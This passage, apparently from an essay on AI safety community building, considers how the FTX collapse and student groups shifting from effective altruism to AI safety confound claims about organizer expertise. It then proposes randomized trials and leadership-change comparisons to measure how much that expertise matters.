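FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. Rose wrote in 2024 that the movement had spent much more freely before the collapse. With less money for retreats, flights and salaries, fewer people would have taken up community building, whatever they knew about AI. The scandal also damaged effective altruism's reputation, and CEA saw moderate declines in engagement in 2023 and 2024. Someone comparing 2022 with 2024 could therefore mistake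 a shortage of money and recruits for a solution to the meta trap.

Many groups changed their focus from effective altruism to AI safety. Bergal thinks that before 2023 far more people reached useful AI safety work through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. People who join an AI safety group have already chosen the subject, while someone who joins a general group may end up giving to global health charities, a good outcome that a count of AI safety jobs leaves out. The change therefore raises the placement rate even if organizers do nothing differently. It also coincided with the arrival of better-informed leaders, because students who care about AI are more likely to start a group devoted to it.

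### A comparison that would isolate expertise

Separating the effect of expertise from these changes would require comparing groups in the same year that differ only in what their leaders know. The cleanest way is to assign discussion leaders at random. A university with more applicants than one section can hold could give some sections a leader with research experience and others a well-prepared student, and keep the readings, room and dinner the same. The organizers would then follow everyone admitted, including those who left after the first week, for two or three years.

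A study comparing expert-led and student-led sections would need more people than a single group has. Suppose that 14% of people in student-led sections enter the field, as at UBC. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 130 people on each side if expert leaders doubled the rate to 28%, about 460 if they raised it to 21%, and about 2,300 if they raised it to 17%. Members of a section also influence one another, which increases all of these numbers. On its own, Georgia Tech, which admits about 170 people a year, would need more than five years to detect the rise to 21%. Twenty groups of 40 could recruit enough people for the same test in a little over a year.

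This trial would test the effect of discussion leaders' knowledge, but not that of the organizers who choose programs and advise members. To study organizers, researchers could instead follow groups through changes of leadership, which happen every year or two. If placements rise after a better-informed student takes over, but don't rise over the same period in groups whose new leaders know about as much as the old ones, expertise becomes a more likely cause. The analysis would have to adjust for any changes in funding, hours and the quality of applicants.

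| Data needed | Possible source |
|---|---|
| What each organizer knew before the year began | Pathfinder's recorded answers, graded by someone who doesn't know the group's results |
| Everyone admitted, including those who left | Groups' application records |
| Organizers' hours, budgets and applicants' earlier interest in AI safety | Pathfinder budgets and application forms |
| Research, policy and organizing jobs two or three years later | Talent Commons, or a search like the one Kairos has already done |
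| Reasons for leaving | Short interviews by someone outside the group |

Kairos has most of what such a study requires and hopes that Talent Commons will eventually track the impact of field-building programs. The graders would need to score the three kinds of expertise separately, because a single score for knowledge would hide which kind made a difference.
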